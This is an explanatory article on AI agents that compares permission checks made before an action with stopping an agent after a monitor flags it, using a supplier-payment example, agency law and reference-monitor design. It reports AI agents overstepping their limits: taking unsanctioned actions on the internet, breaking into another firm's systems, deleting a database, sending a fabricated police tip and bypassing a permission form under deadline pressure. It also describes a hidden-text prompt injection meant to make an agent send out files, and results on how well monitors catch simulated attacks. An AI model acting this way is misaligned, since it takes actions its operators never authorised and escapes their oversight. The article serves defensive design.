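# Pre-execution authorization and post-detection intervention for AI actions: whether they are distinct safety mechanisms

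## The two mechanisms and the question between them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that acts on other systems, for example by sending payments or changing files. Its operator can guard against forbidden actions in two ways. Pre-execution authorization requires a rule or an authorized person to permit an action before it takes effect. In post-detection intervention, a monitor or a person notices a problem, and someone then pauses, stops or isolates the agent, or reverses what it did. Some engineers and security vendors hold that these are separate safety mechanisms, and that successfully stopping an agent is no evidence of whether its action was permitted. Others use the same terms for both, or build both into one component.

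### From a model's output to an outside effect

A person who asks a chatbot for a draft reads it and decides what to do with it. Agents act without waiting for that review. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* distinguishes them from earlier AI products by their ability to connect to software tools and carry out whole sequences of actions at machine speed. The harness is the software that links the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that the harness determines which actions the agent can take. When the model produces text that requests a particular tool with particular values (a tool call), another program runs the tool, using passwords and access rights.

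Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and an employee tells it to settle this month's packaging invoice. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists the stages that typically follow. The agent interprets the request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, translates the plan into tool calls and ends with a concrete operation with every value filled in. Here that operation is a transfer of EUR 8,500 to an account the company has never paid before. The employee mentioned neither the sum nor the account, so someone who approved the request has not yet seen what the agent is about to do. "Action" therefore has to mean the concrete operation, with its exact target and values.

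The point of effect is the moment an action first changes something outside the agent, after which nobody can simply withhold it. The supplier payment reaches this point when the bank receives the order. The company can still ask to cancel, but it now needs the bank's help. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) formally defines what it means for an action to have occurred, tying each action to one change in the system's state. A "protected execution" has taken place on a particular run of the system exactly when the chosen threat model (the account of which dangers matter) counts the action as consequential and the change tied to that action happened during the run. This is true even if the surrounding job never finished or the change was later reversed. If the supplier refunds the company, for example, the payment still happened. The paper also distinguishes occurrence from permission.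 A request can come back as "permit", "deny" or "conditional", and none of these results establishes that the action took place.

### What each mechanism asks

Pre-execution authorization is a decision, made before an action takes effect, that a rule or an authorized person permits it. A permission check is the component that makes and enforces this decision. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, separates the point where a system decides from the point where it enforces the decision. It says many companies have only the first, so they can score a risk but the workflow continues regardless of the score.

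*Faramesh* (2026), a design for pre-execution authorization, allows an interface through which an agent could cause outside effects to run if and only if a prior evaluation has returned "permit". Any code path that bypasses this check violates the design, even if the rules would have allowed the action. If no decision arrives, perhaps because an approver is on holiday, the system withholds the action under default deny and lets it go ahead under default allow.

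Post-detection intervention begins after a sign of trouble. In a recent cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the institute detected unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

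An interruption, or stop for short, can be narrow or wide. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

Zentera, a security vendor and an interested party, says in *AI Agent Guardrails* that detection shows what is happening, while authorization determines what may happen. The table also lists how each mechanism fails and what it leaves behind.

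| | Pre-execution authorization | Post-detection intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a rule or an authorized person permit this action? | Is something going wrong? |
| When it acts | Before the point of effect, on every action it covers | After a monitor or a person notices a problem, often with some effects already in place |
| Silent failure | An action bypasses the check, or a badly written rule lets it through, and it looks like ordinary business | Nobody notices, and the agent carries on |
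| Record | The exact action, the decision, and the rule or person behind it | The alert, who stopped the agent, when and why |

Detection and authorization can both fail silently. An AI model made by Anthropic sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test agent whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned a deadline, the agent skipped the request form within seconds and tried to change the permissions directly. If it had been using a shared administrator account, the change would have gone through. The log would have shown a service account doing something it was able to do, with no record of who wanted the change or whether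 anyone had approved it.

### One payment, followed twice

The company requires a named person, here the finance manager, to approve any payment above EUR 5,000. The agent proposes paying EUR 8,500 into the new account.

With a permission check in place, and nothing else, the payment goes like this:

1. The agent issues a tool call with the amount, the account number and the invoice number.
2. The check intercepts the call before it reaches the bank and compares the amount with the limit.
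3. It finds no approval on file, holds the payment and shows the finance manager the exact sum and account.
4. The manager approves, refuses or does not answer. Under default deny, only an approval releases the money.
5. If the manager approves, the check records the agent, the manager, the sum and the account, and releases that payment once. If the agent changes the account number, it has to ask again.

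Now take away the check, give the agent the bank credentials and leave a monitor watching:

1. The agent issues the same tool call, and the order goes to the bank.
2. The monitor compares the order with the company's payment history and raises an alert, because the account is new and the sum is unusually large.
3. An analyst stops the agent and revokes its credentials, so that no further orders go out.
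4. Someone contacts the bank. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* works through a similar hypothetical and makes the point that stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent. The business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.
5. The log shows the alert, the analyst's name, the time and the reason.

In the monitored version, nobody looked up the EUR 5,000 rule. The monitor reacted to novelty and size. It would have raised the same alert if the finance manager had approved the payment that morning, and it might well have raised no alert for an unapproved EUR 6,000 payment to a familiar supplier.

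The permission check also misses some harms. It confirms that the manager approved a payment, but if the manager approved a fraudster's account number, the company loses the money. The check also judges one action at a time, so two payments of EUR 4,250 would both pass under the company's limit. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a series of individually approved operations can add up to one catastrophic outcome.

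### A muddled vocabulary

Writers on the subject use the same terms for both mechanisms, which makes the dispute harder to follow. The ISACA article uses "intervention" for a layer that allows, constrains or blocks an action *before* execution. Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* uses "kill switch" for a deterministic control on execution, which is much closer to a permission check than to an emergency stop. Axios's survey of kill switches includes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would not run without valid authorization.

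A detection product can also confuse the two mechanisms by using the language of authorization. According to SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time*, the Israeli start-up Sweet Security sells a product that learns normal behaviour from more than a billion events a day and flags anything outside it as "unauthorized". By that standard, a payment to a new supplier could count as unauthorized even if the finance manager had approved it.

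### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Intervention after detection may come too late, largely because agents act so quickly. In *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that agents can operate at far greater speed and scale than humans. An agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. TechInformed's *AI kill switch misses the point: here's what you need instead* cites the incident to argue that humans have almost no time left to intervene. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents also worried that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

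NIST expects that asking a person to approve everything beforehand will cause "consent fatigue", in which users who face too many requests click "allow" by reflex to keep their work moving. Software can check requests fast enough to keep up. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 measurements for an automated permission check that Uchibeke designed. Even with such a check, the EUR 8,500 payment would have to wait for the finance manager.

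The subject's public vocabulary comes from politics. In July 2026, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that the phrase "kill switch" makes an institutional problem sound like an engineering one. Having a switch does not settle who may press it or on what evidence. In *The kill switch that never got pressed*, Cerbos, which works in authorization, drew a different lesson from the same incident: a security team caught the agents by noticing something anomalous.

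Companies now sell both mechanisms. Biometric Update's *Runtime authorization becomes the next layer of AI agent security* describes identity-security firms moving into the approval of individual agent actions. Delinea bought StrongDM and built its technology into a service that allows, blocks or refers each action to a human. Neo, a start-up, launched with $100 million in funding to control what agents and other autonomous software do inside companies. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* describes a product that ends a running agent, prevents it from launching again and cuts off its network access. Much of the writing that argues for a sharp line between the two mechanisms comes from people promoting their own permission systems. They may be right, but their claims need checking against sources with less at stake.

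The US government has published guidance on both mechanisms. On October 16, 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them under the headings prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Eleven days later, NIST published ten tenets on agents' identity and permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* paraphrases one of them as keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try.

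### Three questions

A stop does not necessarily show whether an action was permitted. An analyst who halts the supplier agent may not learn anything about the finance manager's approval. That depends on what triggered the stop and whether anything in the system compared the payment with the rule.

Edward Meyman makes the strongest claim that the two mechanisms differ in kind. His paper presents "execution-time authorization" as a category of its own that cannot be reduced to guardrails, access management or monitoring tools. Some working designs don't fit this distinction well. The system in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) has a kill switch inside the permission check, which reads the switch on every authorization and stops the agent by refusing its next action. A blocking monitor is also hard to classify, because it judges a proposed action for signs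 of harm, as a detector does, but can block the action before it takes effect, as a permission check does.

Do laws and standards treat them as different? Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. A duty to be able to stop a system is also different from a duty to get permission for each of its actions. *Article 14 at runtime*, an advocate's post on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that the EU AI Act's article on human oversight already has to be applied to each action an agent takes. Whether the Act's text supports that reading is debatable.

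## Why stopping an action does not show that it was permitted

A company can mistake its ability to stop actions for evidence that they were permitted. It usually does so indirectly, since hardly anyone would say outright that a payment must have been permitted because an analyst stopped it. For example, a company may show that it can halt its agents within seconds and then treat whatever it did not halt as authorized. It may also take a successful stop as a sign that its payment rules work, although nobody compared the payment with a rule.

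### The argument step by step

1. A permission connects one action to a rule, or to a person entitled to decide, and it has to be in place before the action takes effect.
2. A stop records a different fact: a trigger fired, or a person became worried, and somebody interrupted the agent.
3. A trigger can fire on an action that the rules allow, and it can fail to fire on one that they forbid.
4. So a stop alone does not establish whether the rules allowed the action. The absence of a stop does not establish it either.

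The argument depends mostly on the claim that what triggers a monitor can differ from what the rule forbids, as it did for the monitor that reacted to the supplier's new account. The two would match for a monitor that looked up the finance manager's approvals and fired only when one was missing. If that monitor stopped a payment, the stop would show that the manager had not approved it, but only because the monitor had checked for approval as the rule required. If it also checked before the bank received the order, it would be hard to tell apart from a permission check.

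An earlier approval is not enough if it no longer holds when the agent acts. Suppose the finance manager approves a payment on Monday, the government sanctions the supplier on Tuesday, and the agent pays on Wednesday. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) lists new sanctions and revoked approvals among the reasons a valid payment instruction can lose its authority before it settles. The same timing matters in American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006), a summary of legal rules that American courts often follow, an agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal (the person it acts for) wants it to act that way.

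### One payment, four outcomes

Suppose the company with the EUR 5,000 rule also has a monitor that raises an alert whenever the agent pays an unfamiliar account, and an analyst stops whatever the monitor flags. The agent pays the packaging supplier EUR 8,500 in October, when the account is new, and the same sum in November, by which time the monitor treats the account as familiar.

| | October: new account, so the monitor raises an alert | November: familiar account, so no alert |
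|---|---|---|
| The manager approved the payment | Permitted and stopped. The supplier waits for money the company owes it. | Permitted and not stopped. Ordinary business. |
| The manager did not approve it | Forbidden and stopped. The analyst interrupts a breach of a rule that nobody looked up. | Forbidden and unnoticed. The money leaves, and nothing looks odd. |

An investigator with only the monitor's log would see an alert for October and none for November, but could not tell which payments broke the rule.

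When the analyst stops a payment that the manager approved, neither has necessarily made a mistake, since checking a new account is sensible. The manager's approval still stands unless someone with authority over payments withdraws it. Stopping an unapproved payment also does not show that the EUR 5,000 rule worked, since the same payment would have gone through a month later.

A monitor can react inconsistently to the conduct it is meant to catch. Axios reports that Anthropic, in a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tested its automated monitoring using 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time, never caught 20, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. Those 12 attacks were no more acceptable in the trials where the monitoring missed them. Because Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, the proportions may not hold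 for ordinary misbehaviour.

### What a stop is worth as evidence

A stop is evidence of whether an action was permitted whenever the monitor fires at a different rate on forbidden actions than on permitted ones, but it cannot settle the question on its own. Some advocates go too far in holding that a stop is no evidence at all.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are forbidden. The monitor flags 80 of the forbidden payments and 2 percent of the 9,900 permitted ones, which adds 198 false alarms. An analyst stops all 278 flagged payments. An alert raises the chance that a payment was forbidden from 1 percent to about 29 percent (80 out of 278), which is a good reason to investigate. But about 71 percent of the payments the analyst stopped were permitted.

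The monitor lets 9,722 payments pass, of which 20 are forbidden. A payment it lets pass is therefore 99.8 percent likely to be permitted, but any payment by this agent was already 99 percent likely to be permitted without a monitor. Nearly all of the confidence comes from how rarely this agent breaks the rules. If half its payments were forbidden and the monitor fired at the same rates, about one in six of the payments it let pass would be forbidden. Calculating any of these percentages requires first comparing a sample of payments with the rule.

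### Who makes the argument

GOLDAi, a company that wants to sell a permission system to banks, states the argument clearly in its *Response to Consultation*. The consultation, on AI, was held by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The Board had observed that monitoring AI agents may require a second AI. GOLDAi replied that such monitoring still governs behaviour and "does not answer the prior question of what authorizes a regulated action". It asks for an explicit decision by the institution before each consequential action. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses her commercial interest and a pending US patent application on parts of the design.

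GOLDAi also points to an example in the Board's own report. A bank's agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before the bank uses it. The bank therefore requires permission to change its detector, and its analysts can judge a proposed rule before seeing what it catches.

Das, who signs as an independent inventor, promotes a design in which protected hardware or software holds back each action until it verifies authority for that exact action. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document whose publication by the Internet Engineering Task Force does not make it a standard. Its central claim is that "a model may be authorized to compute while remaining unauthorized to act." Das adds that a failed check must prevent the action, not just raise an alert while the action goes ahead. Futurium's *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*,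 a personal post, makes nearly the same point about AI outputs. It promotes a system that withholds the cryptographic keys an action needs until every check passes. Both texts use the unusual term "execution-finality", so they may not be independent of each other.

Chris Ciappa's *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance* describes monitoring and correction as steps that come after a system has exercised authority. He likens prevention to access controls, and monitoring and correction to audit logs. He concludes that prevention is "categorically stronger than correction" in national security and wherever people's rights are at stake. Ciappa is the founder of Samirac Partners and sells a $250 review of AI system architecture.

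Readers can check the basic argument without trusting any of these people, because it rests on what "permitted" means and how monitors work. Ciappa's conclusion that a permission check is the better safeguard needs much more support, because it does not follow from the fact that stopping an action fails to show it was permitted. The evidence for it is thin. GOLDAi says that its working prototype shows only that its requirements can be met together. GOLDAi has not tested whether the design reduces unauthorized actions compared with the alternatives.

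### Permitted actions can still do harm

Conversely, a permitted action can be harmful. The finance manager may approve a genuine EUR 8,500 invoice on a day when the company needs the money for wages. An alert from a monitor that tracks the bank balance would be justified, and an analyst might rightly hold the payment.

GOLDAi acknowledges that a rules engine can be wrong in the same way every time, whereas a model may be wrong in unpredictable ways. If the engine's rules misread a regulation, it makes the same bad decision for thousands of customers. A discriminatory rule remains discriminatory even when it is enforced perfectly. Withholding an action can also do harm, for instance by freezing a legitimate customer's account or delaying a payment that somebody depends on.

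An action can also be unobjectionable in itself and still lack permission. Ciappa gives the example of an agency letter denying a benefit. The wording may be faultless, but the letter violates due process if nobody with authority decided to send it. A monitor that checks for offensive or deceptive text would not flag it.

### Approval after the event

Agency law complicates the claim that permission has to come first. Suppose the agent pays the supplier on Tuesday without approval, and on Thursday the finance manager reviews the invoice and accepts the payment. Lawyers call this ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes a definition under which ratification affirms an earlier act, which then has effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". The manager's acceptance can therefore supply the legal authority that the agent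 lacked when it made the payment.

The power to ratify has limits, mostly because it lets the principal decide with hindsight. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who was the Restatement's official Reporter, compares it to an option that the principal can exercise after seeing how the market has moved. DeMott explains that ratification requires both the principal's consent and a result that is fair to the other party.

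Consent requires the principal to know all the material facts and approve something specific. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court held that, without further investigation of the facts, his conduct did not clearly amount to ratification. He had signed no statement that accepting the fund's money would approve the settlement. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts, also requires "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve" the act, made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

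Fairness limits when a principal can ratify. If the AI agent had ordered packaging without authority, an American supplier could withdraw before the company ratified the deal. An English supplier could not, as DeMott notes, because under English law the ratification takes effect from a date before the attempted withdrawal. In Germany the supplier can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal. Most legal systems also prevent a company from ratifying only the favorable parts of a contract. Ratifying to avoid a loss does not necessarily excuse the agent. If an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim in the bankruptcy and still hold the agent liable.

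A company also cannot ratify just anyone's acts. In the Ninth Circuit case, a marketing firm had sent an unlawful text message, and the plaintiff argued that five defendants had ratified it. The American Law Institute reports that the court held they could not, because the firm lacked the required relationship to them. An AI agent may raise a similar problem, because the American Law Institute defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another, and software does not obviously fit that definition. Courts may have to apply these rules to an AI agent's payment by analogy, or through the company that runs the agent.

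Permission does not always come first in law, because a company can ratify an action afterwards. But stopping an action still does not show that it was permitted. On Tuesday, the analyst stops the agent after the money has left. On Thursday, the manager may accept the payment or reject it, and the record of Tuesday's stop will be the same either way. Ratification also cannot make the payment a case of pre-execution authorization. The company may accept the legal consequences, but nobody had decided whether to allow the payment when the bank received the order.

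The case is harder if the manager knew all about the payment and could have objected but didn't. According to DeMott, silence by itself does not show consent, even from a principal who knows all the material facts. But a court may infer consent if the principal kept the benefit, or if earlier dealings gave the other party reason to expect an objection. Countries differ in how readily they infer consent from silence. Belgian law treats a long silence as implied ratification, whereas South African law requires that an intention to ratify be the only reasonable reading of the principal's conduct. Failing to stop an agent can therefore help to show approval, but only together with facts about what the manager knew and did.

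### Permission given for a whole class of actions

Most of what an agent does probably falls under a standing permission, which somebody gave in advance for a class of actions. For example, the company's rule lets its agent pay up to EUR 5,000 without asking. A payment of EUR 4,250 that nobody stops may therefore have been permitted before the agent proposed it. One could object that in such a system "not stopped" and "permitted" are equivalent.

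Agency law allows standing permission. DeMott writes that a principal may consent to everything an agent does on its behalf, and that this consent "lurks" in the background, so the principal need not repeat it for each deal. But when the agent has a conflict of interest, the American Law Institute requires consent to a specific act, or to a type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

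The objection is right about the EUR 4,250 payment. But the permission comes from the spending rule, and the payment would have been just as permitted if an analyst had stopped it. Das disputes even this, because an "always allow" setting can cover an action the user never saw, and in Das's view a person who approves 93 percent of permission prompts is not authorizing each act. Das has a point about the danger of broad permissions, but an action within even a foolishly broad one is still permitted, so the danger is a reason to grant narrower ones.

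A company could go further and adopt a rule that treats the absence of a stop as permission, so that the agent may make any payment the analyst does not object to within an hour. An hour's silence then authorizes the payment because someone with authority adopted the rule beforehand. Without the rule, the same silence might only mean that the analyst was away.

A stop can also change what the agent is allowed to do next. Under the Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If an analyst warns the agent that a supplier's account looks fraudulent, the warning may end a standing permission to pay that supplier, even though nobody has amended the spending rule. Payments the agent made before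 the warning keep whatever authority they had.

The American Law Institute distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act. Ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. If the company revokes its agent's permission but never tells the bank, a later payment could bind the company even though the company had forbidden it. The bank's acceptance of an order therefore doesn't prove that the company permitted it, and neither does the lack of a flag from the monitor.

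### Proof that turns up later

Six months after a payment, an auditor can often establish that it was permitted. She finds the manager's approval for EUR 8,500, sees that it names the right account, and confirms that the manager gave it before the order went to the bank. Her evidence is the approval, not the stop. An alert may have led her to open the file, but if the file contained only the alert, she would know no more about whether the payment was permitted than the analyst did in October.

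She also needs the rule as it stood at the time. If the company raises its limit to EUR 10,000 in December, an unapproved payment made in October is still a breach. GOLDAi recommends that institutions keep the old versions of their rules so that a reviewer can rerun the decision under the version that applied then.

Whether an action was permitted is a separate question from whether anyone can prove it. Suppose the manager approved the payment by telephone and nobody wrote it down. If company policy accepts spoken approval, the payment was permitted, even if the auditor can never confirm it. If the policy accepts only written approval, the payment was forbidden, even if the manager clearly remembers the call. The law makes the same distinction. The American Law Institute explains that where the law requires a signed record of an agent's authority to make a certain kind of contract, the principal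 is generally not bound without one. The record then helps create the authority. GOLDAi similarly contrasts a log that only describes what a model did with a record that the system must have before it can act.

A complete record can still mislead. GOLDAi calls it "evidence, not proof", because it cannot show that the underlying facts were true, that the manager exercised independent judgment, or that the payment system did exactly what the log records. If the manager clicked "approve" without reading, the entry will still look flawless to the auditor.

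### A parallel from search law

American courts have also been tempted to judge an act by its results. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Di Re* (1948), officers approached a car whose driver they suspected of selling counterfeit gasoline ration coupons. An informer in the car was holding some of the coupons and said he had got them from the driver. Di Re was also in the car. The officers had no warrant and no earlier information against him, but they arrested him, searched him at the police station and found counterfeit coupons on him.

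The Court held that the search was unlawful and that the conviction could not stand. According to the summary at the head of the decision, "a search is not made legal by what it turns up". Its legality is settled when it starts. The coupons were excellent evidence against Di Re, but they did not supply the grounds that the officers had lacked when they searched him. A later decision, available on the court rulings database Leagle, cited *Di Re* in reversing another conviction that had followed an illegal search.

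The officers could not rely on Di Re's silence either. According to the syllabus, failing to protest or resist arrest does not give the police probable cause. The unstopped payment is similar, because the lack of an objection cannot create an approval that the rules require.

The parallel applies most closely to the stop itself. An analyst who halts an agent and uncovers a fraud has done something useful, but the discovery does not show that the company had authorized the analyst to halt the agent. To determine that, the company would have to check who has the authority to halt agents and under what conditions.

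Search law protects individuals against the state, while a spending limit protects a company against its own agents. A company can also ratify an unauthorized payment afterwards, but the police cannot make an unlawful search lawful by finding evidence. A company that writes rules for its AI agents can choose between these approaches. It might let the finance manager approve small payments afterwards, but treat any large payment without prior approval as a breach, even if the invoice turns out to be genuine.

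## How a permission check works

Where a permission check sits matters as much as its rules, because a spending limit doesn't constrain an agent that can reach the bank without going through the check. Computer security researchers worked out most of the requirements for such checks decades before AI agents existed.

### The reference monitor

James Anderson's 1972 planning study on computer security for the US Air Force describes a reference monitor, a component that stands between a program and the resources it tries to use, and allows or denies the program's requests. The monitor has to check every request, be protected from tampering by other programs, and be small enough for people to verify. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the first requirement "complete mediation".

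Several common ways of controlling an agent fall short of this. If a company only decides at the start of a session which tools its agent can use, nobody checks the individual payments. If it writes the EUR 5,000 limit into the agent's instructions, anyone whose text the agent reads may be able to persuade it to ignore the limit. A second AI model that judges each proposal is far too large to verify.

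### Why the check sits outside the model

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply the reference monitor to AI agents. They note that a language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and a supplier's invoice as one stream of text. The labels that mark who wrote each part are in the same stream, so an attacker can fake them. In one example, a researcher asks an agent to summarize some papers, and one paper contains white text on a white background telling the agent to find sensitive files and send them out. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data through separate channels.

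Bhattarai and Vu conclude that training alone can't guarantee that a model keeps instructions and data apart. They only sketch the proof, and even if it holds, a well-trained model might still resist almost every attempt to make it confuse the two.

A company could also skip the check and rely on the agent to ask before doing anything risky. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well models judge when to ask. It has 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model has to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user wants a downloads folder cleaned up, and the agent proposes either moving a thumbnail image to the trash or deleting it permanently. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times, for a total of 7,800 evaluations.

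Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two agreed on 149. The ten models matched the majority label 50.6 to 73.4 percent of the time. A crude keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, matched it 69.1 percent of the time and beat eight of the models. Yet the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so a high score is weak evidence that a model responds to the relevant details.

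Pochampally also gave the models tools and had them carry out 48 of the scenarios as tasks in a simulated environment. Every model requested permission less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. In the simulation, for example, the model has to come up with the action itself, and nobody mentions permission.

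One result counts against the need for an outside check. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that determined the right decision, they decided correctly between 97.3 and 100 percent of the time. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing the rule down. Without a written rule, even people disagree. A majority of the students favored acting in 8 of 12 scenarios where the user had not requested the action, while the models almost always held back. But these synthetic tests covered ordinary tasks in which nobody tried to deceive the models. They did not include an invoice with hidden instructions, the case that worries Bhattarai and Vu.

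### From proposal to execution

Bhattarai and Vu divide the process into three phases. First, the agent proposes an action by choosing from a finite list of action types, such as "send email", and filling in the fields. It can't write a free-form command, so it can't request an operation that isn't on the list.

Next, a program outside the model applies the rules to the proposed action's values and to context such as the agent's identity. If the program allows the action, an adapter turns the proposal into a real call to the bank. The adapter is a small trusted program, and ideally the only one with the bank credentials.

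Bhattarai and Vu's check can only allow or deny. Many designs add a third decision, escalate, which refers the action to a person. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes a common format for these exchanges and sorts actions into four tiers. An agent can read freely in the first tier, take reversible actions on its own in the second, and act within a budget in the third. The fourth requires human approval. A check can also move an action to a higher tier. In Saha's example, a transfer of EUR 4,000 would normally fall in the budget tier, but a stricter rule for that kind of effect sends it to a person.

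Saha's protocol and *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) are both Internet-Drafts proposed by individuals, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed either. Das's draft describes the last step before execution in detail.

### The authorization function

Uchibeke defines a permission check as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its values and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed record of who the agent is, what it may do and up to what limits. Π (the Greek letter pi) is the set of rules for that kind of action. The function returns a decision D, which is allow, deny or escalate, and a log entry L. It must have five properties:

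- Determinism: the same inputs always produce the same decision, and no AI model takes part in it.
- Completeness: every valid set of inputs produces a decision.
- Failing closed: an invalid, expired or suspended passport produces a denial, and so do missing rules.
- Non-bypassability: the tool call cannot run unless the decision is "allow".
- Auditability: every decision produces a signed log entry.

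Uchibeke's algorithm runs a series of tests and stops at the first failure. It checks that the passport is active, that it lists this kind of action, that rules for the action exist, and that someone has verified the agent's identity thoroughly enough. Then it applies each rule, for example by denying any refund above the passport's limit. If the passport requires approval, the call goes to a person. Otherwise the algorithm allows it.

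Four of the properties follow from the algorithm itself, but non-bypassability depends on the software around the check. Uchibeke assumes that this software always calls the check and waits for the answer, and describes the result as conditional on that assumption.

The last line of the algorithm allows any call that no rule forbids, provided the passport lists that kind of action. Uchibeke's sample refund rules check the amount, the currency and the reason code, but not the account that receives the money. Under those rules alone, a small refund to a thief would pass. Default deny protects a company that forgot to write any refund rules, but it doesn't stop a refund that only a missing rule would have forbidden.

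### What the guarantee covers

Bhattarai and Vu state their guarantee as a theorem about a function that takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the function is deterministic, contains no language model and evaluates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can make the system execute an action that is missing from the list of action types, or one for which the function returns "deny".

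The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. If a check evaluates every action and blocks whatever it denies, the denied actions won't happen. The theorem is still useful because engineers can see from it which assumptions they have to make true, and the hard one to satisfy is that the check evaluates every action.

The guarantee covers only authorization. The model may still propose dangerous actions, and permitted actions can still do harm. Bhattarai and Vu also propose targets for judging such a system: no forbidden actions executed, fewer than 5 percent of legitimate actions blocked, less than a 10 percent drop in completed tasks, and a median delay under 50 milliseconds. They do not report measurements against these targets.

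### Binding an approval to one action

Suppose the finance manager must also approve the first payment to any new account, whatever the sum. The packaging supplier has changed banks, and the agent proposes paying EUR 850 into the new account. An approval recorded only as "payment to packaging supplier: yes" would cover any amount. Das prevents this by tying the approval to a hash, a short string calculated from the action's details, so changing one digit of the amount changes the hash.

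1. The check puts the proposal into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the fields make no difference, and calculates the hash.
2. The manager sees the sum of EUR 850, the account number and the invoice number, and approves.
3. The check issues a signed authority containing the hash, an expiry time and the name of the one payment gateway that may use it. In Das's sample data, an authority lasts nine seconds.
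4. The agent misplaces a decimal point and sends the gateway an order for EUR 8,500, along with the authority for EUR 850.
5. The gateway calculates the hash of the order in front of it. The two hashes differ, so the gateway denies the order and the bank receives nothing.
6. The authority for EUR 850 remains unused. If the agent sends the correct order before the authority expires, the gateway marks the authority as used and makes the payment in a single step. A second identical order then fails.

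The agent can still propose paying EUR 8,500, but the manager would have to approve that separately. Das reports no tests of this design and discloses related patent applications.

Saha's draft offers weaker protection at this point. An approval counts only if it was for an equivalent action, and it can be used for only one decision. But the permit that the check issues does not yet contain a hash of the action. Saha assumes that the program making the payment will carry out the action that was checked. A compromised program could obtain a permit for EUR 850 and send EUR 8,500. Saha plans a signed permit tied to the exact action and warns companies not to assume that the current version includes one.

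Exact matching can also block legitimate actions. Pochampally compared models' tool calls with the calls the benchmark's designers intended. A rule that required every value to match accepted only 600 of 1,011 calls. Two human reviewers estimated from a sample that 94 to 96 percent of calls carried out the intended action, and most mismatches were differences in format. So if an agent has to write its payment order again after the manager approves it, a harmless change of wording could invalidate the approval. In one of Saha's procedures, the check avoids this by keeping the original request and resuming from it.

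### Limits that add up

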